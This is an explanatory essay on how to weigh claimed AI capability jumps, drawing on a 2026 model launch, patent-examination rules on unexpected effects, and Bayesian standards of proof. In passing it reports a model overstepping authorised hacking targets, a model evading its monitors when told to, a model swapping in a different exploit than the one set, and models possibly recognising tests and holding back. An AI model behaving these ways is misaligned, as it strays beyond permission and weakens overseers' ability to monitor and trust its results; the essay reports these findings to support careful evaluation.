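# What evidence to require before crediting a claimed capability jump in an AI system

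## Capability claims and the words used to judge them

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do. Companies make most of these claims about their own models and publish them on release day with test scores, a safety report and praise from early customers. A company claims a capability jump when it reports a gain larger than earlier progress suggested. Regulators, auditors, board members and reporters then have to decide whether to believe the claim.

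When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", as quoted in Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to Information Age, he also told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system as intelligent as a human.) The most widely repeated figure was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, confirmed the 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and also reported a score of 62.7% under the conditions it applies to every company's models. The foundation called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming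 that it is AGI". In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras called the talk of general intelligence "a marketing strategy".

Nobody can check the claim of "the AGI era" as it stands, because Brockman offered it as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. The documents OpenAI published that day also contain much narrower statements that readers can check.

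### Five kinds of claim

1. *The model scores higher.* In the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the plainest case is the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against 7.8% for Sol. This is a claim about a test. Whether the test measures anything a buyer or a regulator cares about is a further question.
2. *The model produced something new.* For more than a decade mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently brought that down to 240, and OpenAI published a proof, found with Astra's help, that brings it down to 186. A mathematician can check the proof without ever touching the model. How much of the work was Astra's is harder to establish.
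3. *The model is dangerous.* OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for tracking severe risks. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human help.
4. *The model is not dangerous.* In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, the company concludes that Astra stays below the "High" level for AI self-improvement. One piece of evidence is a set of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI still placed under its line. A claim of this sort is an inability claim.
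5. *The model is safer than the last one.* OpenAI gave both models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible and watched whether they strayed beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its production safeguards Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A single working attack on a hardened browser proves that a model can attack hardened browsers, while a hundred failed attempts prove only that those attempts failed. Claims three and four are therefore not equally easy to prove, even though both rely on the same kind of test. A low score also weakens the case for a product in a launch announcement but is reassuring in a safety report.

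"Safer" can also mean more than one thing. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI lists Astra's better behaviour and then reports that the model's written reasoning has become harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes do so. Astra is therefore safer than Sol in that it oversteps less often, but a supervisor would find it harder to notice when it does.

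### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Different benchmarks can support quite different conclusions about the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests, found that Astra's rate of hallucination (confident false answers) on its knowledge benchmark was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%. Astra also scored about 90 points higher than Sol on long office-style assignments, measured in Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess, though its presentation was worse. On the firm's overall index the two models nearly tie, at 61.2 and 60.9, and OpenAI included those two figures in its launch table. A reader could accurately quote the firm's results to call Astra either a leap or a standstill.

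An *agent* is a model that works in steps: it runs a program or clicks a button, sees what happened, and chooses what to do next. It needs ordinary software around it to do this. That software is the *scaffold*, which gives the model its tools, its memory and its repeated attempts. (Many developers and journalists call it a harness.)

The scaffold can affect a score as much as the model does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play grew long, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model.

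That experiment explains the two figures for Astra. The 99.9% comes from a scaffold with OpenAI's memory features, and the 62.7% from ARC Prize's standard one. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasons before acting. With that setting at "none", Astra still got 96.7% in the richer scaffold, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, so the widely reported comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% changed both the model and the scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and acknowledges that the site had published the mismatched pair itself. With both models in the standard scaffold, the jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous. OpenAI can fairly argue that its products run with these memory features, so the higher figure may be closer to what customers get. But Sol should then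 be tested with the same features before the two scores are compared.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI describes its danger tests as a lower bound on what Astra could do. Refusals can also hide ability. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra answered 63% correctly, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%. Astra therefore falls below or above the baseline depending on how refusals are scored.

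*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw the testers had set, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit on the number of steps. Contamination may not explain the whole fall from 100% to 39%, because some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. Astra still led Sol on the new flaws, which is more useful to know than the size of the fall.

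A test is *saturated* when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models in OpenAI's launch table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. A capability jump could barely change the scores on such a test. Saturation also affects tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has retired two hacking tests that it once used to decide whether a model had reached the High level.

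### Burden and standard of proof

Evidence is nearly always incomplete, and two terms from law help in deciding what to do with it. The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The *standard of proof* is how probable a claim must be to be accepted. In common-law countries, civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Patent offices have long applied both ideas to inventors who claim surprisingly good results.

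AI developers make the same choices, mostly without using these terms. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". That wording puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is harmless, so the company treats it as dangerous until someone shows that it falls short of the threshold. By the September launch, OpenAI was claiming that Astra meets the threshold. For the most severe level of biological risk, the burden was reversed, and any doubt the tests left favoured release. Astra scored below OpenAI's line on all four of the current tests, and the company concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. It also wrote that the line was difficult to set for three of those tests, and it called its approach preliminary.

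A standard is of little use if the judge chooses it after seeing the result. In *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, Lampa (2026) describes the usual failure, in which people try a new model with no criteria in mind, see something impressive, and adjust their expectations to fit it. Lampa recommends following ordinary scientific practice and writing down the hypothesis and criteria before running the test. The piece is a personal essay and offers no measurements of how common this failure is, but the advice still applies, both to a board reading a safety report and to a programmer judging a video game that a model wrote in one go.

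### Why a developer's word is weak evidence

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, notes that topping the rankings helps AI companies win customers and sometimes hire engineers, and that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The score listed for Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A later version of the post lists 87.8% again.

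OpenAI said that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points and that it was correcting the figures. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising, and some of the edits helped Anthropic. So the episode is poor evidence of cheating, though it strongly suggests that an outsider could not have told which number was right. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, checked the system card and found that OpenAI had not even stated how many questions the hallucination test contained.

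Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath, the test on which it had just announced a striking score for its o3 model, and had apparently told the test's makers to keep the funding quiet until the announcement. Suppliers also have a stake in capability claims. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that after Astra's launch Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, posted that "AGI has arrived", and the critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

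A company can have a commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is in cybersecurity, because defenders will pay for the same skill that makes it dangerous. OpenAI put Astra's perfect ExploitBench score in the opening paragraph of its launch post, next to the mathematics results, and further down it described plans to open more of Astra's hacking ability to defenders. The cybersecurity claims that Anthropic made for Claude Mythos Preview invite the same suspicion. Outside testing at Astra's launch supported part of OpenAI's claim. In tests by Irregular, a security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That ability matters most to the Critical rating, and at launch OpenAI relied on experiments supervised by its own staff to show it.

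A company benefits more directly from claims of safety, because they clear a model for release. OpenAI chose the tests for Astra, set most of the thresholds and ran most of the evaluations. Its leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient, based on an internal report that the public sees in summary. If a model is found to fall below a threshold, the company also avoids the safeguards that the threshold would trigger. These incentives can bias the outcome without anyone lying, for instance if a team under deadline stops looking for a dangerous ability after the first few attempts fail.

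A developer's statements still have some value, and those that go against the company's interests deserve more credit. OpenAI volunteered that its perfect hacking score might be inflated and that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The danger claim also went against its interests, since OpenAI had to pause internal work that did not meet its new safeguards and warned customers that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

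Someone judging an announcement like Astra's can begin by sorting its claims into the five kinds and deciding, for each, who must prove it and how strong the proof must be. They can then choose a fair comparator (the model, tool or person to measure the new model against), test both under equal conditions, and check that the gain is real and larger than the existing trend would predict. Finally, they can find out who besides the developer has seen the evidence, and decide what to require where nobody has.

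## How patent offices test a claim of unexpected effect

Patent examiners often face a similar problem. An applicant says that a new drug, paint or weedkiller works surprisingly well, and the examiner has to decide whether to believe the claim based only on tests that the applicant ran.

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time. To qualify, the invention must be new, and it must also have been more than an obvious step for a "person skilled in the art". American lawyers call this second requirement non-obviousness, and European and Chinese lawyers call it inventive step. China's *Letter on Submitting Information on Inventive Step and Sufficiency of Disclosure* (2015), sent to the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes the skilled person as fictional. This person has all the common knowledge of the field, can look up everything already known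 in it and can run routine experiments, but has no creativity. Lawyers call the existing knowledge the *prior art*.

Patent offices let an applicant defend an obvious-looking invention with evidence of an unexpected effect. For example, any competent chemist might take a known weedkiller and replace one group of atoms with a similar one. But chemistry is hard to predict, and occasionally the altered compound works far better than anyone had reason to expect. If nobody could have foreseen that improvement, the change was less obvious than it looked.

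Comparative tests can sometimes show that an invention is not as obvious as it appears, but an applicant doesn't need them if making the product was not obvious in the first place. The European Patent Office's *Comparative tests*, a digest of decisions by its boards of appeal, draws this distinction using case T 390/88.

*China* (Wu, 2026), an article by a lawyer at the firm Wanhuida, reports that China's Supreme People's Court took the same view on July 30, 2026. The patent office had refused an application to use two compounds for stimulating hair growth, partly because the applicants had shown no unexpected effect. But the earlier document the office relied on called the amino acid cysteine indispensable for hair growth, and neither compound contained it. The court held that since the prior art did not point to these compounds, the applicants did not also have to prove an unexpected effect.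 Wu blames hindsight, because an examiner who already knows the solution tends to find it obvious. It is reasonable to demand evidence of surprise from a company that claims a capability jump, but a company that claims only that its model can do a certain task needs to prove only that the model can do it.

### The order of proof

At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), the examiner must first make a *prima facie* case of obviousness, one that wins if unanswered, and give reasons for it. According to the USPTO's *Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103*, an examiner may never rest the main case on "common knowledge" without evidence. In *In re Van Os* (2017), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, threw out a finding that a combination was "intuitive" because neither the examiner nor the office's appeal board had explained why it was intuitive.

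Once the examiner has made that case, an applicant who offers no evidence in reply loses. The applicant usually replies with a signed declaration, in which a wilful false statement can lead to a fine or prison. The examiner then weighs all the evidence afresh. *Declaration practice under 37 CFR 1.132 (Rule 132)* (Emch, 2023), a training course for examiners, gives the standard of proof as "more likely than not". Even substantial evidence of unexpected results can be outweighed. In *Richardson-Vicks v. Upjohn* (1997), the patent owner had such evidence for a tablet combining ibuprofen and a decongestant, but the court found the case for obviousness stronger.

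Under the USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2014), examiners give little weight to assertion and praise. In *In re De Blauwe* (1984), the applicants said that earlier heat-shrinkable products split but had not tested any, and the court called their position "mere argument". In *In re Beattie* (1992), seven people skilled in the field praised the invention, but the court gave their statements little value because they offered few facts. An applicant's own sworn statement is less persuasive than a disinterested person's, though an examiner may not disregard it for that reason alone.

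In European practice, someone who attacks a patent as obvious must produce prior art that makes the attack persuasive, and an owner who replies that the invention brings an improvement must prove the improvement. The EPO's *Sufficient evidence for alleged advantages* sets out these duties through the case T 449/23. The owner's legal burden never shifts, but the evidential burden, which is the need to produce the next piece of evidence, can. Once the owner has made a strong case, the attacker must respond with substantiated doubts but does not have to prove the opposite.

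In T 2514/16, the patent owner had demonstrated an effect for at least part of what the patent covered. The opponent argued that the effect would not extend to the rest, but brought no relevant comparative tests and did not convince the board. In T 946/16, the owner described the product simply as "high quality". The board refused to consider quality in the abstract and asked whether the product was better than, similar to or worse than the closest earlier one.

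### When a difference counts as unexpected

Any change to a product can be expected to change its properties somewhat, so the USPTO asks whether they differ so much that the difference is "really unexpected". In *In re Merck & Co.* (1986), the applicant's antidepressant differed from an older one in its sedative effect and in certain side effects on the nervous system, but the court did not find these differences unexpected.

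Whether a result is surprising depends on what people already knew. In *Ex parte The NutraSweet Co.* (1991), a mixture of two sweeteners tasted sweeter than the sum of its parts. This did not count as unexpected because earlier publications had led people to expect it from mixtures of synthetic sweeteners. *In re Corkill* (1985) involved a mixture that did no better than one of its ingredients alone, but the court accepted the result as unexpected because the prior art suggested that the mixture would do worse.

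The Chinese patent office, CNIPA, recognises two kinds of unexpected effect in its guidelines for examiners, *专利审查指南* (2024). A product may have a new property, which is a change in quality, or more of a known property than expected, which is a change in quantity. Either way, a skilled person could not have predicted the change or worked it out by reasoning. In one example, chemists had always used more catalyst in a process to get more product, and an earlier document reported that yields began to rise once the catalyst reached 2% of the starting material. An inventor used between 0.02% and 0.2%, and the yield rose by between 11.6% and 35.7%. CNIPA counts this result as unexpected because it ran against the trend.

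A gain that merely continues a known trend gets no credit. The USPTO's *English Translation of Comparison Chart Patent Examination Guidelines 200930* (2020) sets a Chinese draft beside the text then in force, and both contain the same insecticide example. Chemists knew a family of insecticides whose molecules carried a chain of one to three carbon atoms, and knew that longer chains killed insects better. An applicant then made a version with four carbon atoms, which worked markedly better than the others. It still lacks inventive step because the known trend already led to it. The draft also describes a compound in which the applicant replaced one chemical link with a standard substitute. Chemists would have expected it to behave similarly, but it was about 40 times as active as the original against the growth of cancer cells, and the draft treats that as unexpected.

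The insecticide rule also suits a claimed capability jump. It is easy to apply in the insecticide example because the trend is simple and already published. When experts disagree about the trend, they will also disagree about which results are unexpected.

American examiners add a requirement from *Ex parte Gelles* (1992), that the difference have "both statistical and practical significance". Statistical significance means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Practical significance means that the difference matters. In *Ex parte C* (1992), an applicant reported that a new soybean plant differed in height, flower colour and flowering date, but the appeal board had no basis for judging whether those differences mattered. The display device in *In re Nolan* (1977) improved unexpectedly on two minor measures, but specialists would have expected its most important improvement,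 and the court upheld the refusal. A product does not have to be better in every use. The court in *In re Chupp* (1987) found it sufficient that a weedkiller beat the closest earlier compound against two weeds in corn and soybeans, though it was average on most crops.

European examiners also want the effect described precisely. *Unexpected technical effect; bonus effect*, a section of the EPO's examination guidelines, rejects the statement that new compounds have "unexpectedly good pharmaceutical properties" as too vague to support a patent.

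### Choosing the comparator

The applicant must compare the invention with the *closest prior art*. The American handbook cites *In re Burckel* (1979) for this rule, and the Federal Circuit repeated it in *In re Baxter Travenol Labs* (1991). *Comparison With Closest Prior Art* (2026), an annotated copy of the handbook from the patent consultancy BlueIron, shows that the rule is still in force. To find the closest prior art, American examiners count the features that each earlier document shares with the invention and give more weight to the important ones. Under China's *Letter on Submitting Information on Inventive Step and Sufficiency of Disclosure*, the closest prior art may also be the technology in the same field whose problem, effect or intended use is closest to the invention's.

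An applicant may choose a harder comparison than the examiner did. In *Ex parte Humber* (1961), the examiner had cited compounds without chlorine against a compound that contained it. The applicant tested the new compound against three others that carried chlorine at different positions, and won. When two earlier products are equally close to the invention, *In re Johnson* (1984) holds that beating one is not enough unless they are so alike that testing one gives the same information about the other. An examiner may combine two documents to argue that an invention is obvious, but cannot then require the applicant to compare the invention with the product that the combination would have produced, because nobody ever made that product and it would be the invention itself.

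In the European case T 172/90, the applicant compared the invention with commercially available products. The board found that the applicant had evidently picked them at random, and that outperforming them could not replace a comparison with the closest prior art.

Even a well-chosen comparator can mislead if it differs from the invention in several ways. The board in T 197/86 required the applicant to show convincingly that the improvement comes from the *distinguishing feature*, which is what separates the invention from the closest prior art. This may require making a new sample. If the invention is a new pigment, but the new paint also has a different resin from the old one, the applicant can mix a version of the old paint with the new resin, so that only the pigment differs. The boards have allowed such comparators since T 35/85. Because an altered comparator may no longer resemble the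 actual product, later boards, in T 1323/17 and T 1994/20, also required it to be credible that the effect would appear against the unaltered product.

The board in T 2923/19 combined these points into three criteria. Each sample must adequately represent either the closest prior art or the invention. If several features vary at once, nobody can convincingly credit the effect to one of them. The effect must also be credible across everything the patent would cover.

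### Running and reporting the test

T 524/18 concerned coatings that keep sea life off underwater surfaces. The parties relied on tests of coated panels hung in the sea. The board held that the results were comparable only if the conditions were identical, including the place and time of year, because fouling depends on the local species, temperature, nutrients, current and sunlight. Figures from two separate reports can usefully be compared only if someone can confirm that those conditions were reasonably alike. American examiners follow much the same rule from Emch, which requires conditions to be substantially the same except for the features that are supposed to be new.

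Others must be able to repeat the test. The board in T 234/03 required enough quantitative detail for a skilled person to reproduce the procedure reliably, and it treated a test with vague instructions as irrelevant. In the United States, according to Emch, a declaration should state what the applicant tested, under which conditions, and with what results for both the invention and the closest prior art, and it should include an analysis. Saying that the older product "did not perform well" is insufficient without that product's results. Under *Ex parte Ishizaka* (1992), the applicant also bears the burden of explaining the data and cannot leave the examiner to interpret them.

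In T 2579/11, the patent owner withheld the details of the test protocol for commercial reasons. The board found the results neither verifiable nor plausible, and held that they did not establish success. The commercial reasons may well have been genuine, but they did not make the results easier to check.

Some effects can only be judged by people. In T 702/99 the question was how a cosmetic feels on the skin. The board wanted conditions that made the testers as objective as possible. It said testers should preferably work "blind", without knowing which product they are trying, and have had no part in the invention, the research behind it or the patent application.

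American examiners also consider motive when an applicant argues that an earlier document is no obstacle because the method it describes failed. A skilled worker who failed at first would adjust the method and try again. According to Emch, examiners should therefore not give great weight to failures by experimenters "who have no interest in succeeding". The same caution applies when a developer claims that its own model cannot do something.

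### How far a result reaches

A patent's *claims* are numbered sentences that define what the owner would legally control. Applicants tend to write claims that cover much more than their experiments do. In *In re Lindner* (1972), the applicant had tested one composition but sought a patent on a great many. The court found no adequate basis for concluding that the others would behave like the one tested.

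*In re Clemens* (1980) shows how exact this comparison can be. The applicant sought a patent on using a better material to remove corrosion at "elevated temperatures" and had tested it at 110°C and 130°C. That phrase also covered 60°C, where the older material already worked well. The court refused the broad claims and allowed a narrow one limited to temperatures above 100°C. Similarly, in *In re Peterson* (2003), a test of an alloy with 2% rhenium did not support a claim to alloys with about 1% to 3%.

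An applicant can sometimes extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones if the trend in the data suggests that the unexpected effect will continue. *In re Kollman* (1979) concerned mixtures of weedkillers in varying proportions. For two mixtures, the effect grew stronger towards the untested part of the range, and the court accepted that it would continue there. For a third, the effect faded to the expected level towards the untested part, and the court did not accept that it would continue.

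The patent claims must also mention whatever produces the effect. If a paint resists fouling only with a special primer, a patent claim that omits the primer cannot rely on the result. China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) translates the Chinese version of this rule, under which describing such a feature elsewhere in the application does not help. The revised wording has applied since January 1, 2026.

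### Data produced after filing

Inventors often apply early, after only a few experiments, and run more when an examiner objects. If patent offices refused all later data, they would penalize inventors for filing early, but accepting all of it would let people file guesses and look for the benefit afterwards.

The EPO's highest tribunal, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, ruled in March 2023 (decision G 2/21) that a board may not disregard evidence of an effect merely because the applicant produced it after the filing date. But the applicant may rely on the effect only if a skilled person, reading the original filing with the field's common knowledge, would have understood the effect as part of the application's technical teaching and of the same invention.

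China has a similar condition. Under CNIPA's *《专利审查指南》修改对照表* (2021), a table of amendments to the guidelines, examiners must consider data submitted after filing, but a skilled person must have been able to derive the effect from the original application. In one example, the applicant may supply blood pressure measurements later because the application explains how to make the compound, states that it lowers blood pressure and describes how to measure this. The 2020 draft was stricter and also had the applicant produce evidence that similar compounds lower blood pressure. American law is looser. The court in *In re Chu* (1995) held that examiners could not ignore evidence of an advantage merely because the original application did not mention that advantage.

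The European and Chinese position suits AI announcements better. A developer should be free to add tests after launch to support what it claimed at launch. If the new tests support a different benefit, the developer has made a new claim, and the original one remains unproved.

### A worked example: one paint, four comparators

Suppose a company invents a paint for ships' hulls, made from a known resin, copper oxide and a new ingredient, a ground mineral that makes up 3% of the paint. The company gives a steel panel two coats and hangs it in a harbour for a year, after which barnacles and weed cover 12% of the surface. How good that result is depends on what it is compared with.

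| Comparator | What differs besides the mineral | Surface covered, comparator | Surface covered, new paint | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap paint from a shop, with no copper | Nearly everything | 60% | 12% | 48 points |
| Closest earlier paint (same resin and copper), figure copied from an old report | A warmer harbour, another year, one coat | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| The same earlier paint, tested beside the new one | One coat, where the new paint has two | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
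| The same earlier paint, tested beside the new one with two coats | Nothing | 15% | 12% | 3 points |

The company says that the mineral makes its paint better, and only the bottom row isolates the mineral. Most of the 48 points came from the copper, the harbour and the extra coat of paint. The figures in every row could still be accurate, and the top row might interest a boat owner in that shop.

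A three-point reduction may still be worth having, but if panels with the same paint often differ by four points, the company needs to test more panels before it can rule out chance. Suppose it tests fifty of each and the gap holds. An examiner then finds an earlier article reporting that each 1% of a similar mineral reduces fouling by about one point. The paint contains 3%, so the gain is real but exactly what a skilled person would have predicted. If the new paint had left only 4% of the surface covered, the reduction would have been 11 points instead of the expected three, and the company would have a good case.

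The company would then have to check what its patent claim covers. If it covers any paint with 1% to 10% of the mineral, a test at 3% is too narrow to support the claim. The company can run further tests across the range or ask for a patent on a narrower range.

### From patent rules to questions about AI

| Patent rule | Authority | Question to put to an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the closest prior art | *Burckel*, *Baxter Travenol*, T 172/90 | Is the comparator the existing system most like the new one in purpose and ability, or one that is easy to beat? |
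| Where two comparators are equally close, cover both | *Johnson* | Did the developer leave out an equally close rival? |
| The difference must be really unexpected | *Merck*, the Chinese insecticide example | What score did earlier progress predict, and by how much did the model exceed it? |
| It must matter statistically and in practice | *Gelles* | Is the gain larger than the noise in the test, and would it change anything for a user or an attacker? |
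| The effect must come from the distinguishing feature | T 197/86, T 2923/19 | Did the scaffold, the computing budget or the human help change along with the model? |
| Conditions must match | T 524/18 | Did someone run both systems under the same settings, or do the figures come from separate reports? |
| The evidence must cover the whole scope | *Lindner*, *Clemens* | Does the announcement cover tasks that nobody tested? |
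| The applicant must explain the data | *Ishizaka* | Has the developer said how it got each number and what the number means? |
| Others must be able to repeat the test | T 234/03 | Could an outsider rerun it from the description? |
| Testers should be blind and independent | T 702/99 | Where people grade the answers, do they know which model wrote them, and who pays them? |
| A secret protocol earns no credit | T 2579/11 | Has anyone outside the company seen the method? |
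| Later data may support only the original effect | G 2/21, China's guidelines | Does the new evidence support what the developer said at launch, or something else? |

### Where the analogy fails

Patent offices run no laboratory tests. In *In re Huang* (1996), a case about sales figures offered as evidence, the Federal Circuit said that the USPTO "lacks the means or resources to gather evidence" for or against what an applicant asserts. An examiner therefore relies on the experiments the applicant chose to run and submit. If the applicant ran ten comparisons and submitted the best three, the examiner may never find out. Rivals with their own laboratories can expose this selective reporting later, when they challenge the patent. In AI, an outside evaluator with access to the model can test it before anyone has to rely on the claim. A regulator that only read the developer's paperwork would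 give up a better check than patent examiners have.

Wrongly accepting a claim about an AI system can also do more harm than wrongly granting a patent. A mistaken patent may lead competitors to pay fees they do not owe or avoid a product they could have sold, but it endangers few people, and a court can cancel it. If a government wrongly accepts that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, no court can undo an attack that results. "More likely than not" is therefore a sensible standard for a paint patent but would be reckless for some inability claims.

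The patent burden of proof can also give the wrong result when applied to AI. An unexpected effect always helps the applicant, so a patent office can safely treat an unproved effect as absent. If the same rule applied to dangerous capabilities, a model would count as harmless whenever the company ran no tests. The patent rules for comparison still help in judging tests of danger, but the rule about missing evidence has to be reversed.

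Patent law also rewards surprise itself. According to the EPO, a product need not be "better" than known ones, as long as nobody would have expected its effect. In an American case, *Ex parte Mead Johnson & Co.* (1985), compounds qualified because they lacked a drug action that chemists would have expected. The four-carbon insecticide, by contrast, killed more insects but earned no patent. A buyer of AI wants a better model, whether or not the improvement surprises anyone. A safety regulator has even less reason to insist on surprise, because a model that improves exactly on trend can still cross a danger threshold.

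The European Patent Office (EPO) does not grant a patent on the basis of an unexpected benefit if a skilled person had only one sensible way forward and would have arrived at the invention anyway. It calls such a benefit a "bonus effect". This rule is fair to competitors who would have done the same thing, but it has no use in judging an AI model. An unforeseen ability to break into computers matters just as much if the developer came upon it by the most obvious route, such as training a larger model.

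Finally, a developer can update or withdraw the AI model that an evaluator needs as a comparator, and a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Neither problem arises with a can of paint. Drug regulators have more experience than patent offices with subjects who know they are in a trial.

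## Deciding who must prove what, and how firmly

The patent standard of "more likely than not" suits decisions in which believing a false claim and rejecting a true one do about equal harm. When one mistake would do more harm than the other, a regulator can calculate a better standard from how much harm each would do.

### Deriving the standard from the cost of error

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Call the cost of crediting it falsely C1 and the cost of rejecting it falsely C2, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. Someone who credits the claim is wrong with probability 1 − p, so crediting costs (1 − p) × C1 on average. Rejecting costs p × C2 on average. Crediting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to:

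p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

When the two costs are equal, the threshold is one half, the usual standard in civil courts. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes C1 ten times C2, so a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. John Kaplan, an American law professor, derived the same rule for criminal trials in 1968.

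Suppose an outside tester says that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If the regulator believes this and it is false, the developer pays for safeguards it did not need and customers wait. If the regulator dismisses the claim and it is true, people may die. If we treat the second mistake as 20 times as bad as the first, the regulator should act on the claim once its probability passes 1/21, or about 5%. The developer replies that the model cannot do this. Wrongly believing the developer is the worse mistake, so the regulator should accept the developer's claim only once its probability passes 20/21, or about 95%.

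Both thresholds lead to the same decision. If the regulator puts the chance of danger at 10%, the danger claim is above its 5% threshold and the safety claim, at 90%, is below its 95% threshold, so either way the regulator requires safeguards. The average loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 if the model is released without safeguards and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if they are required. A regulator who considered only which claim was more likely would release the model without safeguards, despite the higher average loss.

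The 20 is only an example. With 5, the thresholds are about 17% and 83%, and with 100 they are about 1% and 99%. The formula doesn't determine how bad each error is, and people will disagree about that for political and moral reasons. A fair estimate also includes the harm that caution does, such as a treatment that arrives late because a useful model wasn't released.

The consequences of being wrong also depend on who is deciding. A programmer who can cancel a subscription after a month loses little by believing an inflated coding score, so 50% confidence is enough. A hospital that relies on a score to replace the second doctor who reads each scan needs much more confidence, even if the developer makes the same claim.

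### How strong the evidence must be

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change the probability that a claim is true. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

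Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot break into well-defended computers, although the previous model could. A regulator might start by giving the claim a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. The 95% threshold corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Reaching it requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 19 = 361, meaning the evidence must be 361 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

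| Probability before the evidence | Ratio needed to credit a safety claim (odds of 20 to 1) | Ratio needed to act on a danger claim (odds of 1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19,980 | 50 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 5 |
| 5% | 380 | None, already past the threshold |
| 50% | 20 | None |
| 90% | 2.2 | None |

Few single tests have a ratio of 380. Suppose a team of testers would bring out the hacking ability 80% of the time if the model had it, and would always fail if it didn't. Failure is then certain if the developer's claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, which gives a ratio of 5. Three independent failures give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and a fourth raises the ratio to 625, which is above 380.

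Real failures are rarely independent. All four teams may have used the same weak scaffold, or the model may have recognised the tests and held back each time. Suppose a capable model has a 10% chance of failing every test for such a shared reason. Then the ratio can never exceed 10, however many teams try, and the regulator's 5% can rise only to about 34%. The regulator would learn more from a different kind of test, or from evidence that rules out the shared reason, than from a fifth team.

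By the same arithmetic, praise from early customers is weak evidence. If they praise 95% of models that are a leap forward and 80% of those that are not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and praise raises the probability of a leap from 5% to about 6%.

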